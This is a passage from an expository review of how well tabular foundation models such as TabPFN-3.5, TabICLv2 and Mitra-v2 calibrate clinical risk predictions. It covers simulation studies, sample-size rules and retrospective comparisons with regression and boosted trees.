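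The patients in the 48 core scenarios have eight characteristics: six continuous, one of which has no effect on the outcome, and two binary. The true risk depends on them in one of four ways. In the simplest, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the characteristics, as logistic regression assumes. The second adds curved effects of two characteristics. The third adds interactions, so that the effect of one characteristic depends on another. The fourth converts the weighted sum to a risk with an asymmetric curve instead of the logistic one. Ebrahim combined each of these with every pairing of event rate (3%, 10% or 30%) and development sample size (200, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 patients). He scaled the effects so that ranking patients by their true risk gives an AUC of 0.80 at an event rate of 10%. The hardest scenarios, with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, have about six events in the development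 sample.

Ten stress scenarios add complications such as extreme values, 22 columns of pure noise, a categorical variable with six levels, and weaker or stronger curvature. In every scenario the test patients come from the same population as the development patients, so the simulations amount to internal validation under ideal conditions.

The reference method was Firth logistic regression with intercept correction (FLIC). When events are few, some combination of predictors can perfectly separate the patients with the event from the rest, which makes the coefficients in ordinary logistic regression grow without limit. Firth's penalty keeps them finite, and the intercept correction makes the average predicted risk equal the event rate in the sample. The other four established methods were ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the coefficients towards zero), a generalised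 additive model (which fits a smooth curve for each continuous predictor) and LightGBM (boosted decision trees), whose scores Ebrahim recalibrated. He ran the foundation models at their developers' settings, on 200 development samples per scenario, or 150 at the largest size.

The simulations use the ordinary validation measures, with the true risk p\* in place of the outcome. The primary measure is the true ICI, in which the smooth curve is fitted to p\*. A true ICI of 0.01 means that predictions are off by one percentage point on average. The true ICI still tests only moderate calibration, so a regression that misses an interaction can pass.

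### What "equivalent" means

For each measure, Ebrahim computed the difference between a foundation model and FLIC on the same samples, with a 95% interval. He called the model equivalent to FLIC if the whole interval lay within a fixed margin, and better or worse if it lay entirely beyond that margin. He called all other comparisons inconclusive. The margin was 0.01 for the true ICI (0.003 at a 3% event rate), a factor of 1.1 for the slope's distance from 1, and 0.05 for the intercept's distance from 0.

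| Comparison with FLIC | TabPFN-3.5 | TabICLv2 | Mitra-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ICI, 48 scenarios | 44 equivalent, 4 better | 40 equivalent, 4 better, 4 worse | 44 equivalent, 2 better, 2 inconclusive |
| Calibration slope, 48 scenarios | 37 equivalent, 4 better, 7 inconclusive | 36 equivalent, 4 better, 8 inconclusive | 36 equivalent, 4 better, 8 inconclusive |
| Calibration intercept, 16 scenarios at a 3% event rate | 12 equivalent, 1 better, 3 inconclusive | 4 equivalent, 3 better, 5 worse, 4 inconclusive | 12 equivalent, 4 inconclusive |

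These margins are wide. At an event rate of 10% with 3,000 patients, FLIC's true ICI was between 0.006 and 0.009, so no model could have beaten it by 0.01. Ebrahim ran the same comparison with the true risks, and even these were only equivalent to FLIC in 12 of the 48 scenarios. The margins can also hide worse calibration, since TabICLv2 counts as equivalent too, with a true ICI of about 0.013 in those same scenarios. The many findings of equivalence therefore rule out large differences in calibration, but readers who care about half a percentage point need the ICI estimates.

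A foundation model had a better true ICI only in the scenarios with 200 patients and a 3% event rate. In these scenarios, TabPFN-3.5's predictions were closer to the true risks than FLIC's by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points on average, which is a lot when the average risk is 3%. Both were poor options, however. FLIC's median slope in the simplest of these scenarios was 0.53, and a team with six events should probably not be building a model.

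The generalised additive model, which can fit curves, had the worst true ICI of all at 200 patients, 0.043 to 0.053 compared with 0.018 to 0.040 for FLIC. The foundation models are at least as flexible but showed no such loss of calibration, so pretraining seems to protect against the miscalibration that flexibility usually causes in small samples.

### Errors in opposite directions

The models' slopes differed in ways that the verdicts don't show. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, FLIC's risks were too extreme, with median slopes of 0.72 to 0.75, and TabICLv2's were also too extreme, but less so, at 0.83 to 0.85. TabPFN-3.5's risks were slightly too close to the average, with median slopes of 1.02 to 1.19 with 200 or 500 patients. Mitra-v2's slope was close to 1 in four of these eight scenarios and unclear in the rest.

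If a model's predictions are correct at 10%, a slope of 0.75 means that patients given a risk of 30% have a true risk of about 23%, and those given 3% have a true risk of about 4%. With a slope of 1.1, patients given 30% have a true risk of about 33%. At 200 patients, every estimate of the difference in slope favoured the foundation model, but many of the intervals extended past the margin. The official verdict in those scenarios is "inconclusive", which does not mean that there was no difference.

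With large samples, TabICLv2 did worse than the others. Its true ICI stopped improving after about 1,000 patients, and with 3,000 patients at a 3% event rate it was worse than FLIC's in all four shapes. Its average predicted risk in that setting was about 2.4%, compared with a true average of 3%. The likely cause is the default temperature of 0.9, which pushes low risks lower. Ebrahim tested this with 3,000 patients at a 10% event rate. Changing TabICLv2's temperature to 1.0 brought the slope close to 1 and removed about half of the true ICI, while changing TabPFN-3.5's to 0.9 made its calibration worse. He did not repeat the test at 3%, but the predicted risks there were too low, as a temperature of 0.9 would make them. A hospital that keeps the default temperature could therefore get poorly calibrated predictions, and collecting more patients would not fix them.

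### How many patients a calibrated model needs

An average over 200 samples is little comfort to a hospital that has only one. Ebrahim therefore also counted how often a single development sample produced an acceptable model. He called a model weakly calibrated if its average risk was within one percentage point of the true average (0.3 points at a 3% event rate), its intercept within 0.1 of 0, and its slope within 0.1 of 1. These are the shares of samples that passed with 3,000 patients:

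| Event rate | Expected events | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90 | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 300 | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 900 | 75–83% | 29–39% |

At a temperature of 1.0, TabICLv2's share at the 10% event rate rose to between 62% and 71%, about the level of the other models. At the default setting, its share at event rates of 3% and 10% fell as the sample grew beyond 1,000 patients. In small samples the slope varies widely and sometimes falls within the limits by chance, whereas in large samples it stays near 0.9, at the edge of the permitted range.

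Ebrahim required a method to meet the limits in 80% of samples. At event rates of 3% and 10%, no method did so at any sample size up to 3,000 patients. His tables therefore usually list a foundation model as needing "the same" sample size as FLIC, but in those cells neither had met the requirement by 3,000 patients. With all the limits doubled, TabICLv2 needed more patients than FLIC in all 12 combinations of shape and event rate. The other two foundation models needed more in two combinations, and no foundation model needed fewer in any combination.

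Part of the shortfall at a 3% event rate does not depend on the choice of model. Samples of 3,000 patients contain 90 events on average, with a standard deviation of about nine. In nearly a third of samples, the observed event rate differs from the true rate by more than 0.3 points, and FLIC's average predicted risk is off by the same amount because FLIC reproduces the sample's event rate. More than 5,000 patients are needed for the observed rate to fall within the 0.3-point limit in 80% of samples. Pretraining on artificial tables can't provide the population's true event rate, which can be estimated only from patients in that population.

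These results are sobering beside the usual advice on sample size. The old rule of thumb asked for ten events per predictor parameter, meaning per coefficient in the regression. In 2020 Riley, Ensor and colleagues, in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, replaced it with four calculations, of which the researcher takes the largest result. One requires enough patients to estimate the overall event rate π to within five percentage points:

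n = (1.96/0.05)² × π(1 − π)

At an event rate of 30% this gives 323. Another limits the average error in individual risks, and a third limits the gap between the model's apparent fit and its fit in new patients. The calculation that usually decides the matter limits overfitting. For k parameters it is

n = k / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here S is the target for the average calibration slope, normally 0.9, and R² (the Cox–Snell version) measures how much of the outcome the predictors explain. With 20 parameters and an R² of 0.1, the required sample is 1,698 patients. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication that affects about 5% of pregnancies. For a model of it with 30 candidate parameters, Riley and colleagues calculate that 5,249 women are needed, of whom 263 would have the condition. With 20 parameters, the requirement falls to 3,500.

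Most studies fall short of even these minimums. The 2023 systematic review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* calculated the minimum for the 94 studies where this was possible, and 69 of them (73%) did not meet it.

In Ebrahim's core scenarios, the formula's minimum ranges from 323 to 1,845 patients. His largest samples exceeded it in every one and still often failed his test. This is consistent with the formula, which is designed to give an average slope of 0.9. That average is on the edge of his permitted range, and half of all samples may fall below it.

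The formula's recommended sample size also does not always produce the target average slope of 0.90. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, built ordinary logistic regressions on samples of exactly the recommended size in some 12,000 random scenarios. Where the achievable AUC was between 0.80 and 0.85, the average slope in a typical scenario was 0.84. Where the AUC was below about 0.7, the recommended sample was larger than necessary. Pavlou and colleagues found that the sample must be at least 20% larger at an AUC of 0.80, 50% larger at 0.85 and 100% larger at 0.90. In their example, with 24 predictors, an event rate of 17% and an AUC of 0.89, the formula gives 620 patients and simulation gives 1,310. With 620 patients, more than half of the models had a slope below 0.8.

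Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*. When the predictors are strong, many samples of the recommended size come close to perfect separation. The software reports a normal fit, but some of the fitted risks are almost 0 or 1.

Even the right sample size guarantees the target slope only on average. When Pavlou and colleagues used simulation to choose a size that gave an average slope of 0.9, about 12% of the models still had a slope below 0.8. This happened more often in models with few predictors (21% with four predictors, compared with 8% with 22), because the formula requires fewer patients for them. Pate and colleagues, who include the formula's lead author, call the criteria an absolute minimum.

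All these calculations are for unpenalised logistic regression. A foundation model estimates no coefficients from the hospital's data, so there is no k to put into the formula. Riley and colleagues warn that machine-learning methods may need more than ten times as many events per predictor as regression, but their warning concerned methods trained from scratch. Ebrahim's results suggest that it doesn't apply to TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2, which needed about as many patients as a penalised regression.

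A team planning a study could simulate instead, as Pavlou and colleagues do for regression with their R package samplesizedev. The team would generate many samples with the expected event rate, AUC and number of predictors, run the foundation model on each, and look at the spread of slopes. The obstacle is computing time. With 3,000 patients, one run of TabPFN-3.5 took 58 seconds on Ebrahim's graphics card, so 200 samples would take about three hours. FLIC took 0.07 seconds per run on one processor thread.

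### A thousand random designs

Because a grid of 48 scenarios might happen to suit one method, Ebrahim drew another 1,000 designs at random, with event rates from 2% to 40%, samples of 150 to 4,000 patients, 4 to 30 predictors, achievable AUCs from 0.65 to 0.90, and varying amounts of correlation, curvature and interaction. He generated one data set from each design, then fitted a meta-model, a statistical model that uses a design's features to predict the difference from FLIC.

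These results were more favourable to the foundation models. By the meta-model's estimate, their true ICI was lower than FLIC's by more than 0.01 in 25% (TabICLv2) to 38% (Mitra-v2) of designs, and higher by more than 0.01 in none. The Mitra-v2 figure covers only the 828 designs that fitted into the graphics card's memory. For the slope, the foundation models were better than FLIC beyond the margin in 55% to 63% of designs and worse in 4% to 5%.

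The number of predictors explains much of the difference. A design in the middle of the random ranges has about 775 patients, 69 events and 17 predictors, or four events per predictor, compared with about nine events per predictor in the middle of the core grid. FLIC estimates a coefficient for every predictor from the sample and overfits more when there are more predictors for the same number of events. The foundation models gained most in designs with small samples and many predictors.

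The rest of the difference may come from the meta-model. Ebrahim used it to predict the results of the 48 core scenarios, and the protocol required 40 correct predictions before he could say that the grid and the random designs agreed. The meta-model got 12 right for TabPFN-3.5, 12 for TabICLv2 and 15 for Mitra-v2. At 200 patients it predicted a larger advantage for the foundation models than the grid had shown, and at 3,000 it predicted small losses that the grid had not shown.

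A model that simply adds the effects of sample size and number of predictors would be expected to make both errors. If extra predictors hurt FLIC badly in small samples and hardly at all in large ones, such a model applies a single effect somewhere between the two. For the grid's modest eight predictors, it then exaggerates the foundation models' advantage in small samples and understates it in large ones. When Ebrahim later let the two factors interact, the number of correct predictions rose to between 26 and 29. This was a clear improvement, but the analysis was unplanned and the result still fell short of the 30 he required even for partial agreement.

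Under the protocol, the random designs count as the general result when the findings disagree in this way, so the paper's title, which calls the models no shortcut to calibration, is a little too harsh by the paper's own rules. The advantage seems to be real when there are many predictors and few patients, and to mostly disappear with a handful of predictors and an adequate sample. The percentages depend on the ranges that Ebrahim chose to draw from, so they are not the share of hospital studies in which a foundation model would help.

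### Real patients with invented outcomes

Independent, normally distributed predictors are easier to model than hospital data, so Ebrahim also ran a plasmode simulation, using the characteristics of real patients from a stroke trial, a trauma trial and a set of intensive-care records. He fitted a logistic regression to the real outcomes, added a U-shaped effect (of blood pressure, for instance) and an interaction, and drew new outcomes from the resulting risks. Each patient's true risk is therefore known, and no network can have been trained on the new outcomes during pretraining.

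TabPFN-3.5 kept median slopes between 0.97 and 1.08 across these tests, and Mitra-v2 between 0.92 and 1.03. TabICLv2's predictions were too extreme at every sample size, with slopes of 0.77 to 0.93. FLIC did worse than in the artificial data, with medians from 0.40 to 0.97. Even with 3,000 trauma patients, its slope was only 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 in the artificial scenarios. This may be partly because FLIC had no terms for the U-shape or the interaction, and partly because the test patients came from other hospitals or regions. These results are the study's best evidence for the foundation models, but they are among its less certain findings, because Ebrahim cut the foundation models' repetitions from the planned 200 to 50 for lack of computing time and labels the results exploratory.

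### A controlled test with continuous outcomes

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports a second kind of controlled test, on an earlier version, TabPFN-2.5. It covers only regression, the prediction of a continuous quantity, and none of the tasks has a clinical or yes-or-no outcome. The study therefore provides evidence about how TabPFN expresses uncertainty, but not about the calibration of clinical risks.

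They took six mathematical functions with 4 to 40 inputs, added known amounts of noise, and gave each method either 10 or 40 training rows per input. The competitor was a Gaussian process with the default settings of GP+, a software package from their own group. Each method produced a 95% interval for each of 5,000 test points. An interval's score is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better.

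Neither method was consistently better. On the Griewank function with ten inputs and 100 training rows, the Gaussian process scored 0.11 and TabPFN 2.46. On the Rosenbrock function with ten inputs and 400 rows, TabPFN scored 0.50 and the Gaussian process 1.59. The Gaussian process did well where its built-in assumption of smoothness suited the function, and changing that assumption greatly improved its results on two functions where it had done badly. TabPFN's assumptions come from its training tables, and adjusting its settings made no meaningful difference. Each method did better on one of two real data sets, which also had continuous outcomes.

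If errors are normally distributed and the intervals are right, the penalty part of the score should be about a fifth of the interval's width. With the smaller samples, TabPFN's penalties were well below that on all six functions, including about 2% of the width on the wing-weight function with little noise. Its intervals were therefore too wide, which is cautious in the same way as the slopes above 1 that Ebrahim found for TabPFN-3.5. The Gaussian process's intervals could be dangerously narrow. With 40 training rows on a function that describes buckling, they missed so badly that the penalty was 35 times the width. TabPFN's central predictions were less accurate there, but its intervals covered the errors.

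### Whether a test on outcomes would notice

Outside a simulation, users have to judge calibration from outcomes, often with a goodness-of-fit test of whether the outcomes are compatible with the predicted risks. Because the foundation models might spread their predictions in unusual ways, Ebrahim checked whether 11 of these tests still work on them. He drew new outcomes from each model's own predicted risks, so the predictions were correct by construction, and counted how often the tests wrongly rejected them. The rates were between 4.5% and 5.9%, close to the intended 5%, so the tests are safe to use. Only the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed events in ten risk groups, was slightly uneven across scenarios for TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2.

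The tests are weaker at detecting miscalibration. Each test set had 1,000 patients, or 3,334 when the event rate was 3%. The table shows how often each test detected predictions that were off by one percentage point on average.

| Test | Share detected at a true ICI of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Hosmer–Lemeshow | 35% |
| EDGE, with ten risk groups | 40% |
| Cox and GiViTI | 40–42% |
| le Cessie–van Houwelingen | 56% |

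Ebrahim developed EDGE and ran all the tests in his own software package. In the registered comparison, EDGE did better than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test at all four levels of error examined. But its detection curve is almost the same as that of the 1958 Cox test, which checks whether the calibration intercept is 0 and the slope 1. Switching from the Cox test to EDGE would therefore have no obvious benefit for detection in a hospital. The le Cessie–van Houwelingen test did best for small errors because it also uses patients' characteristics and can detect a group whose risk the model gets wrong.

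When predictions were off by an average of five percentage points, the Cox test, GiViTI and EDGE each detected the error in about 98% of cases. When the error is one point, any test that uses only outcomes and predictions is more likely to miss it than detect it. Ebrahim also tried a two-step rule in which a model is recalibrated if the Cox test rejects it, then flagged if EDGE still rejects it. Of the flagged models, 86% to 88% were still inadequate. About half of the models that the Cox test rejected but EDGE did not were also inadequate.

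## Comparisons with other methods on retrospective patient data

Retrospective comparisons use records of real patients whose outcomes are already known. Researchers hide some outcomes, use several methods to predict them from the remaining records, and score the predictions. The scores are noisier than in a simulation, but the data have the gaps, errors and odd distributions of real hospital records.

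TabPFN's reputation comes from a comparison on general benchmark tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) reported that version 2 beat all previous methods by a wide margin on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. In 2.8 seconds, it outperformed an ensemble of the strongest competitors tuned for four hours. Results in clinical research have been more mixed. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 earlier clinical studies and found that TabPFN did best in seven, other methods did best in seven, and the order depended on the task in the remaining seven. These studies handled missing values, rare outcomes and tuning differently, so some of the disagreement may come from data preparation.

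### Twelve tasks and twelve tuned competitors

Shaktah and colleagues used the same procedure to compare TabPFN-2.5 with twelve other methods, including logistic regression, random forests, several kinds of boosted trees and a small neural network. They used twelve yes-or-no prediction tasks from eight public data sets. The cohorts had between 788 and 139,528 patients and between 15 and 1,877 variables. The outcome affected between 2.5% of patients (oesophageal cancer) and 72% (one-year survival), depending on the task. The researchers tuned each method, including TabPFN, over 50 trials, and also ran TabPFN with its default settings. For each task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples from the training patients and computed the AUC on the same test set each time.

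TabPFN had a higher AUC than the best competitor in two of the twelve tasks and a lower one in ten. Most differences were within 0.02. The best competitor was a form of boosted trees in eleven tasks and a random forest in the other. TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times that of the best competitor, even though it ran on a powerful GPU and the others ran on CPUs.

The 16.7% figure understates TabPFN's performance, because Shaktah and colleagues compared it in each task with whichever competitor had the highest AUC on the test patients. If all thirteen methods were equally good, TabPFN would come first in about one of the twelve tasks by chance, and it came first in two. A hospital has to choose its method before it sees the test results. Against any single competitor chosen in advance, such as LightGBM, TabPFN would have done at least as well as these figures suggest, and probably better.

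The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty. They did not overlap in any task, but they reflect only the resampling of the training patients. With 240 test patients, a third of whom have the event, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03 from the choice of test patients alone. The twelve tasks are not independent either, since five use the same registry of colorectal cancer patients in São Paulo. The researchers also replaced missing numbers with −9, which a decision tree can separate from real values with one split. This bypassed TabPFN's own handling of missing values, and it is unclear whether that reduced its performance.

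TabPFN-2.5 and well-tuned boosted trees seem to rank patients about equally well on tables like these. A smaller study, *Clinical Validation Of Tabpfn-2.5* (Aljawawdeh, 2026), supports this. It applied the same version to two surgical tasks without tuning. For predicting which patients would unexpectedly need more intensive care after leaving the recovery room, TabPFN-2.5 had an AUC of 0.814, slightly above those of XGBoost (another kind of boosted trees) and a scorecard, a short list of points that a nurse can add up. For predicting death within 30 days, its AUC was 0.893, about the same as the scorecard's. A hospital that already has a good scorecard may therefore gain little from either TabPFN-2.5 or boosted trees.

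### Sample size, number of variables and rare outcomes

One kind of model could still be clearly better under some conditions, even though average performance is nearly equal. Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, made the widest search for such conditions. They ran 23 models on 94 public biomedical data sets, ranging from health records to gene expression and drug discovery, and tuned nearly all of them over up to 100 settings within a time limit. Among the 21 models that could handle every type of task, TabICLv2 had the best average rank, at only 8.0. The next nine models, which included CatBoost, LightGBM and two neural networks trained from scratch, did not differ significantly from it or from one another. TabPFN-2.5 ran out of time or memory on 11 data sets and counted as joint last on those, yet its average rank was still 8.2. The overall ranking is therefore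 a poor guide to which model will do best on a new hospital's data.

Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues then divided the 78 classification tasks into four groups, splitting them at the median number of samples and the median number of variables. A foundation model had the highest rating in each group. TabICLv2 led in both groups with few variables. RealTabPFN-2.5, the variant with extra training on real tables, led with few samples and many variables. iLTM, a network that some of the same researchers developed, led with many samples and many variables, followed by two neural networks trained from scratch.

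In TabBioMed, the foundation models' advantage over simple methods shrank as the number of variables grew relative to the number of samples. In Ebrahim's random designs, foundation models instead gained most with many predictors and few patients, but those designs had at most 30 predictors and compared the models with FLIC, which estimates a coefficient for every predictor. TabBioMed includes tables with up to 39,969 variables, and its simple methods include the lasso and ridge regression, which shrink most coefficients to zero or close to it. Such tables are also far wider than those used to pretrain TabICLv2, which had at most 100 columns. Compressing the variables into fewer summary columns beforehand helped TabICLv2 on 27 of the 36 data sets with more than 2,000 variables. It helped TabPFN-2.5, which can do some compression of its own, much less often.

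Pretrained models have an advantage when samples are very small. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the developers of a competing network, reproduces the November 2026 leaderboard of TabBench-Bio, an independent benchmark of wide biomedical tables with only 100 training rows each. TabPFN-3.5 ranked sixth of 36 entries with a rating of 1193, against 1000 for a random forest with default settings. On the usual Elo scale, TabPFN-3.5 would beat the random forest in about three of four comparisons, and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, rated 1240, would beat TabPFN-3.5 in about 57%. The intervals of the top six entries overlapped. Most of the clinical studies tested older versions of TabPFN, so their results may understate the performance of current versions.

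*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pham, Nguyen Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN and related networks with boosted trees and other neural networks on small clinical data sets and large intensive-care cohorts, varying the sample size, the number of variables and the rarity of the outcome. TabPFN-type networks did well when there were few patients. On large cohorts, a common approach is *retrieval*, in which software finds the past patients most similar to each new patient and puts only those in the network's context. Pham and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval performed worse as the variables became more varied and the outcome rarer.

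A health record may have a thousand columns, of which twenty matter for the outcome, so a distance that counts all columns equally mostly measures similarity on the other 980. Rare outcomes make this worse. If 1% of patients have the event, a context of 500 neighbours chosen without regard to the outcome contains only about five events. Pham and colleagues' remedy, AWARE, uses the outcomes to learn which patients to treat as similar, and also adjusts the network slightly. It raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking measure that gives more weight to finding rare events, by 0.3% to 4.0% as the training set grew, by 7.0% with many variables and by up to 12.2% with extremely rare outcomes. These gains, which the developers measured themselves, are relative, so 12.2% means a rise from, say, 0.20 to 0.224.

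In a large surgical study, TabPFN's performance also depended on how rare the outcome was. *Precision vs recall in surgical AI* (2026) compared TabPFN with logistic regression, XGBoost and three other methods on six tasks, using records from two medical centres with 67,134 and 6,888 patients. When there were more than 3,000 patients and over 40% had the outcome, TabPFN had the highest recall (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags). When under 20% had the outcome, it had the highest precision (the share of flagged patients who have the outcome).

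This change may largely be an effect of the cut-off rather than the model. If a study flags everyone above a predicted risk of 50%, the usual default, a model that predicts sensible risks will flag many patients when the outcome is common. When the outcome is rare, it will flag only a few very sick patients, most of whom do have the event. The same model would produce quite different figures for a surgeon who acts at a predicted risk of 10%.

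### Intensive care data and the choice of metric

*An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2026) compared models on seven tasks, such as predicting the diagnosis, the length of stay or where the patient went afterwards. It used about 425,000 emergency department stays from one Boston hospital and about 200,000 intensive-care stays from many American hospitals (the eICU database). The foundation models TabPFN-2.6 and TabICL had the best average ranks on the emergency data. On the intensive-care data, XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, was clearly ahead, followed by the two foundation models.

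The ranks are based on the *macro F1 score*. F1 combines precision and recall into one number for each outcome class, and macro F1 is the unweighted average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Computing it requires turning each patient's probabilities into a single predicted class, normally the most probable one. This step penalises calibrated risks when an outcome is rare.

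Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die, and a model correctly assigns a 5% risk of death to 800 patients and a 30% risk to the other 200. Since no risk exceeds 50%, the model predicts that everyone survives, and its macro F1 is 0.47. Rebalancing the risks as if half the patients had died raises the 5% to 32% and the 30% to 79%, so the model then predicts death for the 200 higher-risk patients, 60 of whom die.

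| | Calibrated risks | Rebalanced risks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks in the two groups | 5% and 30% | 32% and 79% |
| Patients predicted to die | 0 | 200 |
| F1 for death | 0 | 0.40 |
| F1 for survival | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Two sets of predicted risks can rank patients identically, yet the set with badly wrong risks can have the higher F1 score. Brima and Atemkeng tuned XGBoost and the other trained models for F1 over 100 rounds and tested them with class weights, which have much the same effect as rebalancing the data. They ran the foundation models without tuning or weights. The comparison therefore favoured the tree-based models, which makes the foundation models' lead on the emergency data more impressive and XGBoost's lead on eICU harder to interpret.

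The amount of context also matters here. The 60% training share could mean up to 120,000 stays for eICU, more than the 100,000 rows to which Shaktah and colleagues cut their largest cohorts for TabPFN-2.5. If a network receives only part of the training data while XGBoost learns from all of it, the result compares two sample sizes as well as two methods. Such a comparison can still be useful if the context size is known, because a hospital with 100,000 past patients faces the same choice. But XGBoost's higher F1 on eICU is weak evidence that trees estimate risk better in intensive care, because F1 measures neither calibration nor ranking across thresholds.

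### Whether the best ranking is also the best calibrated

Few retrospective studies measured calibration, and most of those used the Brier score or a calibration plot. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with logistic regression, three tree methods, four other neural networks and an automated system on eight data sets from one Chinese hospital, using five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. The table shows the first five data sets. The event rates were calculated from the reported sensitivity, specificity and negative predictive value, and the last column gives the Brier score for predicting the average risk for every patient.

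| Data set | Event rate | Highest AUC | Best Brier score | Brier score of the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | TabPFN, 0.887 | TabPFN, 0.134 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 52% | CatBoost, 0.786 | TabPFN and logistic regression, 0.192 | 0.249 |
| 3 | 13% | TabPFN, 0.846 | TabPFN, 0.088 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 18% | TabPFN, 0.842 | TabPFN, 0.101 | 0.149 |
| 5 | 58% | TabPFN, 0.901 | TabPFN, 0.124 | 0.244 |

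This is the best retrospective result for TabPFN on patient data. Its lead on data set 3 was large, with CatBoost next at an AUC of 0.810 and a Brier score of 0.095. Wu and colleagues interpret a lower Brier score as better calibration, but the score also rewards better ranking, which could account for the whole difference on data set 3. Data set 2 is more informative about calibration, because CatBoost ranked patients best there while TabPFN and logistic regression had the calibration curves closest to the diagonal. TabPFN's Brier score was lower on data set 3 than on data set 1, but it was a smaller improvement over giving every patient the average risk (a 23% reduction, compared with 45% on data set 1).

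In the surgical study, which assessed calibration directly, TabPFN's risks were reliable in tasks with more than 3,000 patients but noticeably less so when under 20% had the outcome. Under 20% of patients also had the outcome in Wu and colleagues' third and fourth data sets, yet TabPFN had the best Brier score on both. These findings are compatible because a somewhat miscalibrated model can still have a better Brier score than models that rank patients less well. The temperature of 0.9 in earlier versions of TabPFN might explain the poorer calibration, since it would lower predicted risks most when the outcome is rare, but this explanation is untested in these data.

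Among the other evaluations Ebrahim lists, Varghese and colleagues' study of surgical risk found TabPFN well calibrated. Ebrahim also lists two machine-learning benchmarks, TabReliBench and one by De Melo Costa and colleagues, which found that the foundation models with the best discrimination were not always the most reliable. None of the evaluations Ebrahim found had a preregistered protocol.

TabBioMed clearly shows the same split. On yes-or-no tasks, RealTabPFN-2.5 had the best AUC, but TabICLv2 had better Brier scores and log-loss. Tuning may partly explain this, because Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues chose each model's settings by AUC on these tasks. For RealTabPFN-2.5, those settings included a temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 and the option to rebalance. Neither affects AUC much, so choosing by AUC sets them more or less at random, and half of the random candidates used rebalancing. TabICLv2's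 search allowed only temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 and had no rebalancing option. A team that tunes a foundation model for clinical use should choose the settings by log-loss instead.

One genetic data set in the benchmark shows how far apart ranking and calibration can be. TabPFN-2.5 had an AUC of 0.999 on 1,812 test samples, but its ICI was 0.26, meaning its predicted risks were off by 26 percentage points on average. The predictions were not nearly extreme enough. The elastic net, a penalised regression, had an AUC of 0.995 and an ICI of 0.005. Temperature alone can't explain the gap, because even the highest value in the search, 1.5, would only turn a risk of 99.9% into 99%. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues chose this data set to illustrate the point, and it is not a typical clinical task. They also did not recalibrate any of the models, although doing so might have corrected much of the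 error. Still, a study that reported only AUC would have ranked TabPFN-2.5 above the elastic net.

### What a split of old records leaves open

Nearly all these comparisons split one source of data at random, so they are internal validations. Even within one source, the result can depend on the split. Tran (2025), in *Validation of accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, compared TabPFN with random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost on 992 patients with chronic heart failure, 94 of whom died suddenly. In cross-validation, where each part of the training data is used in turn for testing, TabPFN did significantly better than the other methods. On separate test patients, all the models ranked patients little better than chance, and the order of the methods reversed.

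Tran concludes that success in cross-validation does not predict clinical usefulness, but the data support only a weaker claim. If the test set was a fifth of the cohort, it contained about 19 sudden deaths, and an AUC of 0.60 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.74. The reversal may therefore be due to chance, and a moderately useful model could also have looked useless. Van Calster and colleagues recommend 200 events in the test set for a calibration curve, and Tran's entire cohort had fewer than 100. Significance in cross-validation is also easy to obtain, because the models in different rounds share most of their training patients and their errors are not independent. The same caution applies to the many p-values below 0.01 that Wu and colleagues report from 50 overlapping rounds.

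Random splits are especially likely to overstate performance when patients appear more than once. In the Boston emergency database, for example, each row is a stay, not a patient. If one of a patient's stays is in the context and another is in the test set, a network that predicts by weighting similar context rows can give much of its weight to the same patient's other stay. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues kept related rows on the same side of the split where necessary. *TabArena* (2025), the general benchmark on which developers of the current models compete, excludes tables with repeated subjects, time trends or distribution shift. It also excludes tables with fewer than about 500 training rows, so its finding that foundation models dominate on "small data" does not cover the smallest clinical studies. Other researchers have built benchmarks that split by time or group, and a few teams have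 tested single-disease models at other hospitals.

The competing methods need as much scrutiny as the foundation model. On Wu and colleagues' first data set, the neural network TabNet had an AUC of 0.35, far below chance. This suggests a fault in its training or scoring, so outperforming it is not evidence of a good model. Tran prepared the training data for the tree methods with SMOTE, which adds synthetic patients with the event until the classes are balanced. Unless corrected afterwards, this inflates the predicted risks, so comparing the trees' calibration with that of TabPFN, which received the original data, would be unfair to the trees. Including a strong, simple competitor matters most. Ebrahim cites a systematic review in which earlier machine-learning methods had no advantage over logistic regression for clinical prediction, yet logistic regression gets little attention in several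 of the studies that favour TabPFN.

Selective publication could also bias the published record, since a team that finds its new model no better than regression may not write it up. The even split among the 21 earlier studies is evidence against a strong effect, although twelve of them came from one research group and may reflect that group's habits. Competing interests are easier to identify in the benchmarks. Some of the researchers behind TabBioMed developed two of the networks it includes, iLTM and HyperFast, and they declare this.

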